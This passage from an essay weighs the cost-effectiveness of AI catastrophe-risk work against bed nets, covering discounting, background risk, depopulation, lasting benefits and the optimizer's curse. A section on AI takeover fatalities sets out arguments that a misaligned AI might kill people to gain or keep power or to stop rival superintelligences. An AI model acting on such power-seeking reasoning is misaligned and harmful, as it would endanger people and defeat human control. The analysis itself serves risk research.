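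Duffy modelled twelve scenarios for a $100 million project. They differ in the chance that the project has any effect, the chance that the effect is good, the size of the harm if it backfires, and the amount of risk removed if it succeeds. She measured the results in years of healthy life per $1,000, and bed nets scored 19.1. The nine scenarios she considered at least possible scored from 13 to 844, or 0.7 to 44 times the score for bed nets. The other three scored about 330 to 3,500 times as much as bed nets, but she judged them implausible, partly because they removed far more risk per dollar than even optimistic researchers expect.

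For a tenfold advantage, a project must remove about 1.5 basis points of risk per $1 billion, where a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point. Duffy's three most conservative scenarios fall short. The baseline example removes only 0.1 basis points per $1 billion, less than any of her scenarios. With a 10% chance of catastrophe, it would remove 10, more than any of the nine scenarios she considered possible. Duffy treats causes as competitive if they differ by less than a factor of ten, and by that standard AI risk work and nets are often competitive under the common-sense case. Campaigns for farmed animals did as well as or better than most of her scenarios, depending on how much weight the animals get.

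The chance of doing harm also matters to a cautious funder. Two of the scenarios have almost the same average result, about ten times that of nets, but if the project has an effect, it has a 10% chance of increasing the risk in one scenario and a 45% chance in the other. For a funder with even a mild aversion to wasting money or making things worse, the project with the 45% chance is worse than doing nothing. The project with the 10% chance is still better than doing nothing, but it comes out slightly ahead of nets under one of Duffy's two methods and well behind under the other.

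### How many people an AI takeover would kill

Jones assumes that everyone dies, although a takeover could leave many people alive. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) notes that such work assumes a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals conflict with what people intend, would harm humans, without examining whether it would have reasons to help them.

Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, guesses that a takeover would, on average, kill about half of the people alive, with about a 25% chance of extinction. AI systems might kill people to gain or keep power, or as a side effect of rapid industrial growth, for instance by boiling the oceans. Greenblatt thinks it less likely that they would want people dead as an end in itself.

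He expects survivors mainly because sparing people would probably delay the AI's expansion by less than a month and reduce the resources it could eventually reach by less than a billionth. A very slight concern for humans could be enough for the AI to spare them, or an offer from some other powerful being to give it something in return.

A reader commented on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that slight concern does not normally lead to a slight share of resources. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents does not spend 1% of the fruit budget on apples. The reader added that a billionth of what the AI could reach might be a galaxy, which it could prefer to keeping humans alive. Greenblatt answered that he meant a concern strong enough for the AI to give up that much, and that people often show this kind of restraint towards others. He later became somewhat more pessimistic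 and raised his estimate of the chance that industrial growth kills most people from about 25% to 35%.

Other arguments for expecting mass death are strategic. Nate Soares, in *But why would the AI kill us?*, points out that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, and the first has a reason to prevent that. Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, expects people to fight back and either stop the AI early or give it a reason to exterminate them. He thinks it unlikely that about half would survive. He draws an analogy to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, though about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. His figures imply that a takeover would kill about 89% of people on average.

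Killing everyone may be harder than killing most people. In Scientific American, Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND presents the hypothesis that humans are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed for AI to wipe out. Existential Risk Observatory replies in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that an AI in permanent control would not need to hurry. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, compares AI with historical precedents and finds AI control far more likely than extinction. Among people alive today, though, a catastrophe that kills 7 billion would still cause seven eighths as many deaths as extinction.

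These estimates are guesses, and Greenblatt describes his notes as low-effort. But 50% and 89% differ by less than a factor of two, which is small compared with the uncertainty about the chance of a takeover. If the baseline's 0.1% is a chance of takeover, its advantage falls from 0.4 to 0.2 using the 50% estimate, or to 0.36 using the 89% estimate. Shulman and Thornley's calculation hardly changes, because five ninths of people die in it, which is close to Greenblatt's half. The figures from Hubinger and Hinton already refer to extinction, so they need no such reduction.

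### What people alive today could gain from AI

A calculation limited to existing people also has to include the lives that AI might extend. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, supposes that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. People would then live for another 1,400 years on average, instead of about 40. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone at once, the launch raises life expectancy when:

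(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

Bostrom estimates that building superintelligence would raise the life expectancy of people alive today, compared with never building it, if the risk of catastrophe is below about 97%. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would be 33%. He also considers waiting while safety research lowers the risk, and finds that the best delay is usually less than ten years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety improves slowly.

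Longer lives do not by themselves favour AI risk work over bed nets, because a child saved by a net could also live to benefit. But they do matter when comparing kinds of AI work. About 62 million people die each year, or 0.8% of everyone alive. If superintelligence would prevent those deaths, a policy that delays it by a year has to lower the risk that it kills everyone by roughly 0.8 percentage points to save lives on balance. Safety research that causes no delay does not have to meet that threshold.

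### Robust to discounting, sensitive to a tenfold error

The case for prioritizing AI risk for the sake of people alive today does not depend on the value of the distant future. Discounting at 7% a year roughly halves a benefit that arrives in ten years, but it divides one that arrives in a century by about 870. The case is also compatible with person-affecting views, which hold that outcomes matter through their effects on people who exist or will exist whatever we do. However, AI risk has a much smaller advantage over other causes when only present people count, as the baseline example shows.

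| Chance of AI catastrophe | Share of people killed | Share of catastrophes that $1 billion averts | Cost per life | Advantage over bed nets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | All | 1% | $12,500 | 0.4 |
| 1% | All | 1% | $1,250 | 4 |
| 10% | All | 1% | $125 | 40 |
| 10% | Half | 1% | $250 | 20 |
| 10% | Half | 0.1% | $2,500 | 2 |
| 10% | Half | 0.01% | $25,000 | 0.2 |

Even in the row most favorable to AI risk, its advantage is only slightly more than the thirtyfold gap that 80,000 Hours treats as a close call. If the chance of catastrophe is 1%, a single tenfold error is enough to put bed nets ahead. The least certain input is probably how much risk the money removes. Jones's main case implies that the first $1 billion removes only about 1/90,000 of the risk, roughly 900 times less than Greaves and MacAskill's 1%. At that rate, saving a life costs about $1.1 million, even counting everyone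 in the world. Jones chose his curve with spending on the scale of GDP in mind, so it may understate what the first billion would achieve.

A government could still reasonably pay far more per life than a charity would, because it spends its citizens' money on their own safety. Americans are willing to pay $7 million or more to prevent one death among them, while a donor can save a life abroad for $5,000 by funding bed nets. If Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion package lowers the risk by 0.5 percentage points, it saves at least 25 million lives worldwide in expectation, at up to $16,000 each. Its benefits to Americans can then exceed 20 times its cost, but bed nets may save about three times as many lives per dollar.

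Donors might do better by campaigning for such a package than by paying for it. Suppose that $1 million of campaigning led a government to spend an extra $100 million on it. At $16,000 per life, that would save 6,250 people, at a cost to the donor of $160 each. This leaves out whatever good the government would otherwise have done with the money, and the hundredfold return on campaigning is a guess.

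## The view that corrected models remove most of the advantage

Many objections to longtermist estimates are ethical. Some critics deny that creating happy people is a benefit, some distrust bets on small probabilities, and others put duties to the present generation first. Thorstad thinks it is difficult for these objections to succeed as long as work on existential risk looks orders of magnitude better than the alternatives. Greaves and MacAskill, for example, estimate that early efforts to detect asteroids saved lives at an expected cost of 14 cents each, and moderate ethical doubts are unlikely to outweigh so low a cost. Thorstad therefore grants the total view and questions the models instead.

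Bed nets can come out ahead even if no single correction is enough to put them there. If one correction removes three orders of magnitude and another removes half an order of magnitude, a modest doubt about ethics or tractability may be enough to remove the rest of the advantage. In the baseline example, the corrections and doubts together have to remove 3.7 orders of magnitude if there are 10^14 future lives, and 13.7 if there are 10^24.

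The "mistakes in the moral mathematics" that Thorstad corrects are mostly disputable assumptions about the world. The models he criticises assume that one generation can change the risk over the whole future. They also leave out dangers that the work being evaluated does not affect, and assume that the population stays close to the maximum a planet or galaxy could support.

### What a safer century is worth

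The model behind the first two corrections extends work by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski, as Thorstad (2022) explains in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*. A later version of the argument, *High risk, low reward*, sets it out in its simplest form. Every century that humanity survives has the same value, v. Every century also carries the same risk of extinction, r, and nothing after extinction has any value. Humanity gets through this century with probability 1 − r, through this one and the next with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore:

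v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r) ÷ r

The future is worth four centuries like this one if the risk is 20% per century, and 999 if the risk is 0.1%.

Suppose that someone now cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves later risks as they were. The chance of getting through the century rises by fr. Getting through it secures the century itself, worth v, and the expected future after it, worth v(1 − r) ÷ r, which add up to v ÷ r. The gain is:

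fr × v ÷ r = fv

The level of risk cancels out, because halving a 20% risk removes ten times as much danger as halving a 2% risk but protects a future only a tenth as long. Even abolishing all existential risk for a century would add only v. With ten billion lives per century, v is ten billion lives, or one ten-thousandth of the 10^14 in the baseline example.

If the cut in risk is a fixed number of percentage points rather than a fixed fraction, it is worth less when risk is high. Removing a tenth of a point is worth 0.001v ÷ r, so it is worth a hundred times as much when the total risk is 0.2% as when it is 20%. Thorstad concludes that each side has often made arguments that support the other. People who stress how dangerous the world is are implying that each point of risk reduction is less valuable, unless they can also show that the danger will pass.

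More generous versions of the model raise the value of reducing risk less than one might expect. The table shows the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth when later centuries are worth more than this one, perhaps because they have more people. With linear growth, the tenth century is worth ten times as much as the first, and with quadratic growth it is worth a hundred times as much.

| Growth in the value of a century | Risk of 20% per century | 2% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
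|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Linear | 0.5v | 5v | 50v | 500v |
| Quadratic | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v | 5 million v |

Growth produces very large values only when risk is low. Lowering the risk in every future century also makes little difference. If the risk is 20% per century, permanently cutting it by a tenth is worth five ninths of a century, and cutting it by nine tenths is worth 45 centuries. Someone who believes both that risk is high today and that reducing it is astronomically valuable therefore needs the time of perils hypothesis, or something close to it.

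### Cumulative risk and risk per century

Bostrom's claim that removing one millionth of one percentage point of risk is worth 100 million lives looks different in this model. His Earth-bound future lasts ten million centuries. For humanity to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of surviving that long, the risk in each century has to satisfy:

(1 − r)^10,000,000 = 10^-8

The solution is a risk of about 1.8 in a million per century (Thorstad gives 1.6). Many longtermists put this century's risk at 15–20%, roughly 100,000 times higher. A reduction in cumulative risk, the chance of a catastrophe at any point in the whole period, can therefore sound tiny but require an enormous fall in the risk per century.

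Bostrom assumes one billion lives per century. Under the formula fv, adding 100 million lives would therefore require this century's work to cut the century's risk by a tenth. If the risk were 20%, it would have to fall to 18%, a drop of two percentage points rather than a millionth of a percentage point.

Keeping cumulative risk low also depends on people not yet born. If the present generation runs a one-in-ten risk, about 100,000 later generations would have to run no risk to bring the average down to one in a million per generation. They would have to make sacrifices mostly for the benefit of others, and no generation can punish its descendants for refusing.

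Bostrom's multiplication is still correct, and his figure holds if humanity would almost certainly last a billion years after escaping one near-term danger. The dispute is about the level of risk in later centuries, which his example leaves out.

### The biosecurity model

Thorstad tests his corrections on a published estimate. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, considered a programme to bring the world's health systems up to international standards, at a cost of about $250 billion for a century of protection. They assumed that it would remove 1% of the risk of extinction from biological weapons, and that extinction would destroy 10^16 years of life, or about ten billion people for a million years. The cost per year of life saved is then:

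cost ÷ (chance of extinction per century × years of life lost × share of the risk removed)

The chance of extinction is the hardest input to estimate, so they used three methods. The first is a survey of participants at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophes. The second starts from an official risk assessment of research on dangerous pathogens and guesses that one in 10,000 of the resulting pandemics would be an existential catastrophe, a figure they call somewhat arbitrary. The third extrapolates from the death tolls of past attacks and wars.

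Thorstad keeps these inputs but also assumes a total risk of 20% per century. The table shows the cost per year of life if the programme lowers biological risk by 1% in every future century, and if it does so only in this century.

| Source of the risk estimate | Chance of extinction per century | Original cost | 20% total risk, cut in every century | 20% total risk, cut in this century only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
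| Survey | 0.05% to 2% | $0.125 to $5 | $50 to $2,000 | $250 to $10,000 |
| Pathogen research | 0.00016% to 0.008% | $31 to $1,600 | $12,500 to $625,000 | $60,000 to $3.1 million |
| Past attacks and wars | 0.005% to 0.014% | $18 to $50 | $7,100 to $20,000 | $35,000 to $100,000 |

Thorstad's ranges for the survey estimate are narrower, at $50 to $200 and $250 to $1,000, because he copied the lowest chance as 0.5% instead of 0.05%. This error makes his case look weaker than it is. His benchmark for bed nets is about $100 per year of life, and every figure in the last column is worse.

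The last column is also the fairer comparison with the original, since the $250 billion pays for one century of protection. Every cost in that column is 2,000 times higher than in the original because the expected future shrinks from 10,000 centuries to five. If the total risk is 1% per century, the expected future is 100 centuries and the same correction raises costs only 100-fold.

However, Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite a World Bank estimate that the programme would also prevent at least a fifth of all pandemics, and the costs in the table leave out the lives this would save. When work to prevent extinction also has large ordinary benefits, correcting the model of the far future reduces the work's total value by much less than 2,000-fold.

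### Background risk in the baseline example

The same correction applies to the baseline example, which assumes that humanity is sure of 10^14 future lives if it avoids an AI catastrophe. The corrected version assumes ten billion lives per century for as long as humanity survives, up to 10,000 centuries. The future lives at stake are then the expected number after this century.

| Background risk per century | Expected future lives | Cost per life | Advantage over bed nets |
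|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^14 | $1 | 5,000 |
| 0.1% | 10^13 | $10 | 500 |
| 1% | 10^12 | $100 | 50 |
| 20% | 4 × 10^10 | $2,500 | 2 |

A background risk of 20% removes 3.4 of the 3.7 orders of magnitude by which AI risk work beats nets. AI risk work stays ahead, since nets would overtake it only at a background risk of about 33%, but a small error elsewhere can then reverse the ranking. If the $1 billion averted 0.1% of catastrophes instead of 1%, AI risk work would save a life for $25,000 and be only a fifth as cost-effective as nets.

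The bottom row combines a very high total risk with a very low risk from AI, which is an odd pair of beliefs. Most people who put total risk near 20% do so largely because of AI. Ord's 10% for AI, for example, makes up most of his total of about one in six. With a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe and a 20% total risk in every century, the $1 billion saves 40 million future lives at $25 each, a 200-fold advantage. The case for AI risk work therefore gets stronger with higher estimates of AI risk and weaker with higher estimates of other risks.

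For the much larger futures, the result depends on when people leave Earth. Thorstad calculates that a risk of 20% per century would reduce the 10^36 lives of a settled Milky Way to 4 × 10^25, which is still enormous, but he generously assumes that the galaxy is full from the start. The Milky Way is roughly 100,000 light years across, so filling it would take on the order of a thousand centuries even near the speed of light. At a constant risk of 20% per century, the chance of surviving that long is about 10^-97, which eliminates nearly all the expected value of settling the galaxy. At 1% the chance is about 1 in 23,000, so most of the estimate's orders of magnitude remain.

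Few people are certain of one constant rate of extinction risk, and when the rate is uncertain, lower values have more effect on the estimate. The economist Nicholas Stern's review of climate change put the risk at 0.1% a year. *Extinction risk and longtermism* cites Yew-Kwang Ng's view that this is at least ten times too high. In the baseline example, Stern's rate gives a cost of about $1,050 per life, and a rate ten times lower gives about $100. For someone who finds the two rates equally credible, the cost is about $180, because most of the expected lives come from the lower-risk case. Averaging the two rates before calculating the cost would give about $550.

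The same post also questions whether a constant rate should include AI risk. Nuclear war is a danger for as long as the weapons exist, whereas superintelligence may be a transition that humanity gets through once or not at all. If AI makes up most of this century's risk, the 20% figure is no guide to risk over the next thousand centuries. Later risk could still be high, since new dangers could replace AI, but the bottom row of the table has little support.

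### How many people there will be

The 10^14 figure also assumes ten billion lives per century for a million years, but demographers expect the population to start shrinking within the lifetime of today's children. Geruso and Spears (2023), in *With a Whimper*, take the United Nations projections to 2100 and suppose that fertility everywhere settles at the 2020 US rate of 1.66 children per woman. Since a population needs slightly more than two children per woman to replace itself, each generation would be smaller than the last. Annual births, which peaked in 2014, would fall from about 140 million to 10 million by 2445.

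Fewer than 30 billion people would then be born from now on, compared with 120 billion so far. The exact fertility rate makes little difference. To the nearest ten billion, South America's rate of 1.8 leads to 30 billion future births and South Korea's 1.0 leads to 20 billion. In the baseline example, 30 billion future lives give a cost of $3,300 per life, a 1.5-fold advantage over nets, while 20 billion give $5,000, the same as nets.

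This correction is about as large as the one for a 20% background risk, but the two do not multiply. At 20%, the expected future is already only a few centuries long, and most of the projected births occur in those centuries, so applying the second correction after the first lowers the number of expected lives only modestly.

The evidence that fertility will not soon recover is fairly strong. In 27 countries with good records, the average number of children women have over a lifetime has fallen below 1.9, and it has not risen above two again in any of them. Geruso and Spears disagree with people who expect groups with high birth rates, such as the Amish, to reverse the decline. They argue that fertility is falling in those groups too, and that many of their children adopt the habits of the wider society. Thorstad doubts that technology will reverse the decline by making children easier to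 raise, since washing machines, disposable nappies and shorter working hours have not stopped it so far.

Population projections for the distant future are less reliable. The United Nations' 1990 forecast of the 2025 population was wrong by only 3.6%, but demographers can be that accurate over a few decades because many of the future parents are already alive. That is not the case for the year 2400. Geruso and Spears use their projection to show how quickly the population could become small enough to be vulnerable, and they do not expect the decline to continue all the way to extinction.

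Most of the expected future lives could also come from an unlikely recovery in fertility. Geruso and Spears cite a forecast with a 90% chance that world fertility stays below replacement until 2300, which leaves a 10% chance that it doesn't. If a recovery in that 10% of cases led back to ten billion lives per century for a million years, the expected number of future lives would be 10^13, and AI risk work would save them at $10 each. Bentham's Bulldog makes the same reply with a 1% chance that people eventually fill the space available. A return to replacement fertility does not guarantee a million years of stable population, so 10^13 is probably too high. Still, 30 billion is a far better estimate of the most likely number of future births than of the expected number.

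If the projections are right, other work may be more valuable than preventing extinction. Thorstad suggests raising the number of future births could matter orders of magnitude more than protecting a future of 20–30 billion people. Geruso and Spears also want longtermists to take depopulation seriously, partly because a smaller population would produce fewer new ideas and might not survive shocks that a larger one could. The problem may be large and neglected, but Geruso and Spears know of no policy that has brought fertility back to replacement and kept it there.

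Digital minds would greatly change the projections, because their numbers would not depend on how many children people want. Thorstad leaves them out of his population estimates but points out that minds programmed to value expansion might come much closer than humans to the largest possible population. Anyone who values digital and human minds equally might then put the safety of digital minds before that of humans. Thorstad leaves readers to judge this implication.

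Geruso and Spears doubt that anyone should be confident that digital minds will arrive within 300 years, before the number of scientists and engineers collapses. That doubt matters less in comparisons with AI risk. People work on AI risk because they expect very powerful AI fairly soon, and if they are right, it will arrive long before the population has shrunk much. It is a separate question whether such systems would have lives worth counting.

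### Whether other benefits last as long

The corrections so far reduce the value of AI risk work and leave the value of bed nets unchanged. Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, instead ask whether other work might have equally lasting effects. Longtermists usually assume it does not. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that a catastrophe that kills 99% of people is closer in badness to no catastrophe than to one that kills everyone, because the survivors could rebuild. His argument holds only if the population recovers.

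Alexandrie and Eden measure persistence with what they call the long-term value ratio:

long-term value ratio = share of present and future lives lost ÷ share of present lives lost

Extinction eliminates 100% of both the present and the future population, so the ratio of the percentage of the future population lost to the percentage of the present population killed is 1. For a war that kills 10% of people, the ratio is below 1 if the population later catches up to where it would have been without the war, 1 if it stays 10% lower forever, and above 1 if it falls further behind.

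The ratio measures cost-effectiveness only under Alexandrie and Eden's assumption that governments care about present lives and divide their spending so that the last dollar spent on preventing each catastrophe saves the same number of them. If the last $1 billion spent on preventing extinction lowers its probability by one in a million, the last $1 billion spent on preventing the war must lower its probability by ten in a million, because the war would kill a tenth as many people. If the war would also leave the population permanently 10% lower, each $1 billion saves the same share of the future, one millionth.

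Whether a population catches up depends on how many children the survivors have, and the paper compares three economic models of that choice:

- In the social determinants model, norms about family size decide. Survivors have as many children as they would have had anyway, so a population that loses half its members stays half as large. The ratio is 1 for a catastrophe of any size.
- In the Malthusian model, natural resources limit the population. Survivors have more land and other resources each, become richer and have more children until the population reaches its old limit. The ratio is below 1.
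- In the Barro-Becker model, capital such as machines and buildings can grow without a fixed limit. A shortage of workers raises wages, which makes children more affordable but also makes the time spent on them more costly. The ratio can be above or below 1.

With standard inputs, the Barro-Becker model implies that the population partly recovers after losing less than 13% but shrinks further after a larger loss. The ratio is highest for a catastrophe that kills about 35%, but even then it cannot exceed 1 ÷ 0.35, or about 2.9, because no catastrophe can destroy more than the whole future. Under this model, preventing such a catastrophe could therefore be somewhat better than preventing extinction, but not orders of magnitude better. Alexandrie and Eden conclude only that ratios above 1 are possible.

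Their firmer result concerns events that destroy people and capital together. If a nuclear war killed half the population and destroyed half the factories and buildings, each survivor would have as much capital as before. Wages and the reasons for having children would stay the same, so the population would remain half as large. Alexandrie notes in a summary that even the Malthusian model doesn't imply a recovery if the war also destroys half of the natural resources.

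### Bed nets with lasting effects

Alexandrie and Eden combine a bed net programme with investment to show that a donor could buy a lasting benefit of this kind. Saving a life costs $5,000. Keeping capital per person constant costs another $40,000, which has to come from money that people would otherwise have spent on consumption and has to benefit the people the nets save. The total of $45,000 makes a world population of 8 billion one person larger, and in the Barro-Becker model it stays larger by the same proportion for ever.

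If the future holds 10^24 lives, spending $100 on this programme saves about 2.75 × 10^11 of them, roughly a thousand times Greaves and MacAskill's figure of 2 × 10^8 for pandemic preparedness. Alexandrie and Eden don't compare the programme with AI risk work, but we can do so using the baseline example. Its 1 in 100,000 chance per $1 billion comes to 10^12 lives per $100, which puts AI risk work ahead by a factor of 3.6, compared with a factor of 5 × 10^13 in the usual comparison with nets.

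That factor of 3.6 is the same for any number of future lives. The $1 billion saves 22,000 people through nets and investment, or 80,000 in expectation through AI risk work, and counting future lives multiplies both numbers equally. In the social determinants model, the extra investment is unnecessary, so $1 billion spent on bed nets alone saves 200,000 people. AI risk work is then 0.4 times as effective, the same as when only people alive today count. One structural assumption can therefore cancel the whole effect of counting future lives. That assumption may not hold even on its own terms, however, because parents who aim for a certain family size may have another child after losing one. Saving a child would then add less than one person to the population.

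Alexandrie and Eden warn against taking their estimate literally. It requires the Barro-Becker model to hold indefinitely, although technology may change how people reproduce, and they describe the combined programme as unconventional and perhaps politically impractical. They argue only that other work may be worth as much as preventing extinction, not that preventing extinction is worth less than longtermists believe. Their assumption about government spending also fits AI poorly. If Jones is right that governments spend far too little on AI risk even for the sake of people alive now, an extra dollar spent on AI risk saves more of those people than a dollar spent on other dangers, and the ratio does not account for that difference.

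In a Malthusian future, saving individual lives has no lasting effect, but adding resources does. The expansion of the universe puts about 2 × 10^-8 per cent of the reachable galaxies out of range each year, so settling space sooner would permanently raise the number of people it could support. This still compares poorly with preventing extinction, because $1 billion would have to bring settlement forward by about 50,000 years to match the 1 in 100,000 chance in the baseline example.

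How much the challenge reduces the advantage depends on the share of expected future lives that are in Malthusian worlds, where the population returns to a resource limit. AI risk work keeps its value whether or not populations recover, while nets have lasting effects only if populations do not recover. In the social determinants model, the advantage over plain nets is 0.4 if that share is zero, 4 if it is 90%, and 4,000 if it is 99.99%.

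Modern fertility does not fit the Malthusian model, since birth rates have fallen as incomes have risen. But Alexandrie and Eden acknowledge that resource limits could return, either because evolution favours people who want large families or because AI brings rapid growth until energy or land runs out. They add that such futures might dominate the expected total even if they are unlikely, because some of them contain the most value. The 10^24 figure draws on estimates of how many lives planets and stars could support, so nearly all of those lives belong to a future in which the population grows until it reaches a limit. Someone who relies on that figure therefore has little reason to think that the effects of bed nets would last, and much less reason than someone who expects a small, stable population on Earth.

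## The view that the estimates should be shrunk, or not reduced to one number

A sceptic can accept every step of the baseline example and still distrust the answer, because the inputs are guesses. Some sceptics keep a single estimate but move it towards what comparable projects usually achieve. Others think the evidence supports only a range, which may be too wide to rank AI risk work against bed nets.

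### Moving an estimate towards a prior

In GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), Holden Karnofsky criticises donors who multiply several rough guesses and treat the product as the expected value of a donation. Suppose someone could save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit. If their wild guess is that giving the $1,000 to medical research would save two lives, this method implies that they should let the child drown and donate the money.

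Karnofsky compares the problem to choosing a restaurant. He thinks 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars clearly count for more than three reviews averaging 5. The beer-rating site BeerAdvocate dealt with this by giving every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average score, which was then 3.66. Under its formula, the restaurant with three reviews would score 3.97 and the one with 200 reviews 4.70.

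The imaginary reviews act as a prior, a starting belief that evidence then adjusts. Bayes' theorem gives the correct weights if the true values and the errors both follow normal distributions. Estimates of AI risk work differ by many orders of magnitude, so it makes sense to apply the theorem to the logarithm of the advantage:

weight = s² ÷ (s² + e²)

log(adjusted advantage) = weight × log(claimed advantage) + (1 − weight) × log(prior advantage)

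Here, s is the standard deviation of the true advantages of comparable projects and e is the standard deviation of the error in the estimate, both in orders of magnitude. If the prior advantage is an expected value, the adjusted advantage is also an expected value. The table assumes that s is 1 and that a donor initially expects the project to be exactly as good as bed nets. The last two columns use the advantages from the baseline example with 10^14 and 10^24 future lives.

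| Error in the estimate (orders of magnitude) | Weight on the estimate | Claimed advantage of 1,000 | Claimed advantage of 5,000 | Claimed advantage of 5 × 10^13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80% | 250 | 910 | 9 × 10^10 |
| 1 | 50% | 32 | 71 | 7 million |
| 1.4 | 33% | 10 | 17 | 37,000 |
| 2 | 20% | 4 | 5.5 | 550 |
| 3 | 10% | 2 | 2.3 | 23 |

A claimed 1,000-fold advantage therefore shrinks to tenfold if the typical error is a factor of about 25, and nearly disappears if the error is a factor of 1,000. The last column probably shrinks the largest claim too little, since an estimate that relies on 10^24 future lives could easily be wrong by more than three orders of magnitude. If the error is ten orders of magnitude, the claimed 5 × 10^13 shrinks to 1.4.

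The results depend just as much on the prior. If true advantages vary more, with s at 2, a claim of 1,000 with an error of two orders of magnitude shrinks to 32 instead of 4. But a prior advantage of 1 is generous, because GiveWell picked bed nets for being unusually good. If a donor keeps s at 1 but expects a comparable project to do a hundredth as much good as nets, a claim of 1,000 with an error of 1.4 orders of magnitude shrinks to 0.46, which makes nets the better choice.

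In his own example, Karnofsky applies the theorem to the values themselves and not to their logarithms, and as a result larger claims can get smaller adjusted values. He sets the prior's mean at 0 and its standard deviation at 1, and considers a claim of size X whose error is also X. The adjusted value is X ÷ (X² + 1), which is about 0.1 for a claim of 10 and 0.001 for a claim of 1,000. A stranger who threatens to harm astronomical numbers of people therefore gains nothing by raising the number.

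Chappell's average over models has the opposite effect, since a 1% credence in an advantage of 5,000 adds 50 to the average however doubtful the other models are. Both methods obey the rules of probability, but they differ in how fast credence falls as the claimed value rises. With Karnofsky's normal prior, it falls extremely fast. Toby Ord commented under the post that he agreed with adjusting raw estimates but thought neither a normal nor a log-normal prior was right for threats like the stranger's. Karnofsky does not propose a numerical prior for charities. He trusts his intuition more than a formula that leaves out most of what he knows, and he gives more weight to conclusions that several unrelated arguments support.

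### The optimizer's curse

Comparing many causes is another reason to distrust the best-looking one. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worse than estimated, even if none of the estimates is biased, because overestimated options tend to rank highest. In their simplest example, repeated on the reference page *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth zero and each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average. With a hundred such options, it would be about 2.5.

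The curse is weaker when the true values are further apart, because it then takes a larger error to rank the wrong option first. Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed this in a correction to their original figures. The remedy is to shrink all the estimates before ranking them. In *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician who published a similar analysis a year after Smith and Winkler notes that both papers use hierarchical Bayesian methods, which estimate the prior from the whole set of options. Once a donor has shrunk every estimate correctly, the top-ranked option needs no further penalty.

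Lists of threats to humanity seem especially vulnerable to the curse, since nobody can check the estimates. The blogger titotal (2026), in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, simulated someone who makes such a list:

1. The program draws the true extinction probabilities of 100 threats from a power law with an exponent of 2, starting at 1 in 10 million. Threats above any given level of danger are ten times as common as threats above ten times that level.
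2. It multiplies each probability by a random error with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, so about two thirds of the estimates are within a factor of 100 of the truth. It rounds anything above 100% down to 100%.
3. It picks the threat with the highest estimate and compares the estimate with the true value.
4. It repeats all this several thousand times.

Typically, the top-ranked threat is estimated to have about a 1% chance of wiping out humanity, while its true chance is around one in a million. The median overestimate is a factor of 60,000. Most of the true probabilities lie within a factor of 100 of each other, but the estimates span about ten orders of magnitude, so a threat's rank depends mostly on the error in its estimate. The largest overestimate among 100 threats is about 2.5 standard deviations, or five orders of magnitude.

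| Settings | Median overestimate of the top threat |
|---|---|
| 100 threats, exponent 2, error of 2 orders of magnitude | 60,000 |
| 10 threats | about 1,000 |
| 1,000 threats | about 1 million |
| Error of 1 order of magnitude | in the hundreds, by titotal's rule of thumb |
| Exponent 1.5 and error of 1.5 orders of magnitude | over 100 |
| Exponent 3, 1,000 threats and error of 3 orders of magnitude | about 1 trillion |

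The overestimate disappeared only when titotal combined a very low exponent, few threats, small errors and a strong tendency to underestimate every danger.

However, these figures are medians, and expected value depends on the mean. With an exponent of 2, applying Bayes' theorem lowers an estimate by 2.3 × e² orders of magnitude, unless that would take it below the model's minimum of 1 in 10 million. The next table applies this to a threat with an estimated probability of 5%.

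| Error in the estimate (orders of magnitude) | Median true probability | Mean true probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3% | 2.6% |
| 1 | 0.025% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 0.00004% | 0.0023% |

With titotal's error of two orders of magnitude, the 5% is more than 100,000 times the median but only about 2,000 times the mean, which is 0.0023%. If that mean replaces the 0.1% in the baseline example, AI risk work is still about 115 times as cost-effective as nets with 10^14 future lives. When only present people count, it falls from 0.4 times as cost-effective as nets to 0.009 times. The curse therefore weakens the case for AI risk work most when future generations are left out.

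In another simulation, titotal made half of the threats "grounded", with an error of one order of magnitude, and half "speculative", with an error of two. In the median case, the top speculative threat looked 175 times as dangerous as the top grounded one but was actually a quarter as dangerous. Ord rated the existential risk from AI 100 times as high as the risk from nuclear war, a smaller gap, so he could rank nuclear war first if he thought his AI estimate was that much less certain. A commenter, MaxReith, pointed out that if all the estimates are equally uncertain, the threat with the highest estimate is still the best choice, however exaggerated that estimate is. Shrinking changes the ranking only when some estimates are less certain than others, as they are when donors compare AI risk work with bed nets.

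### How far forecasters disagree

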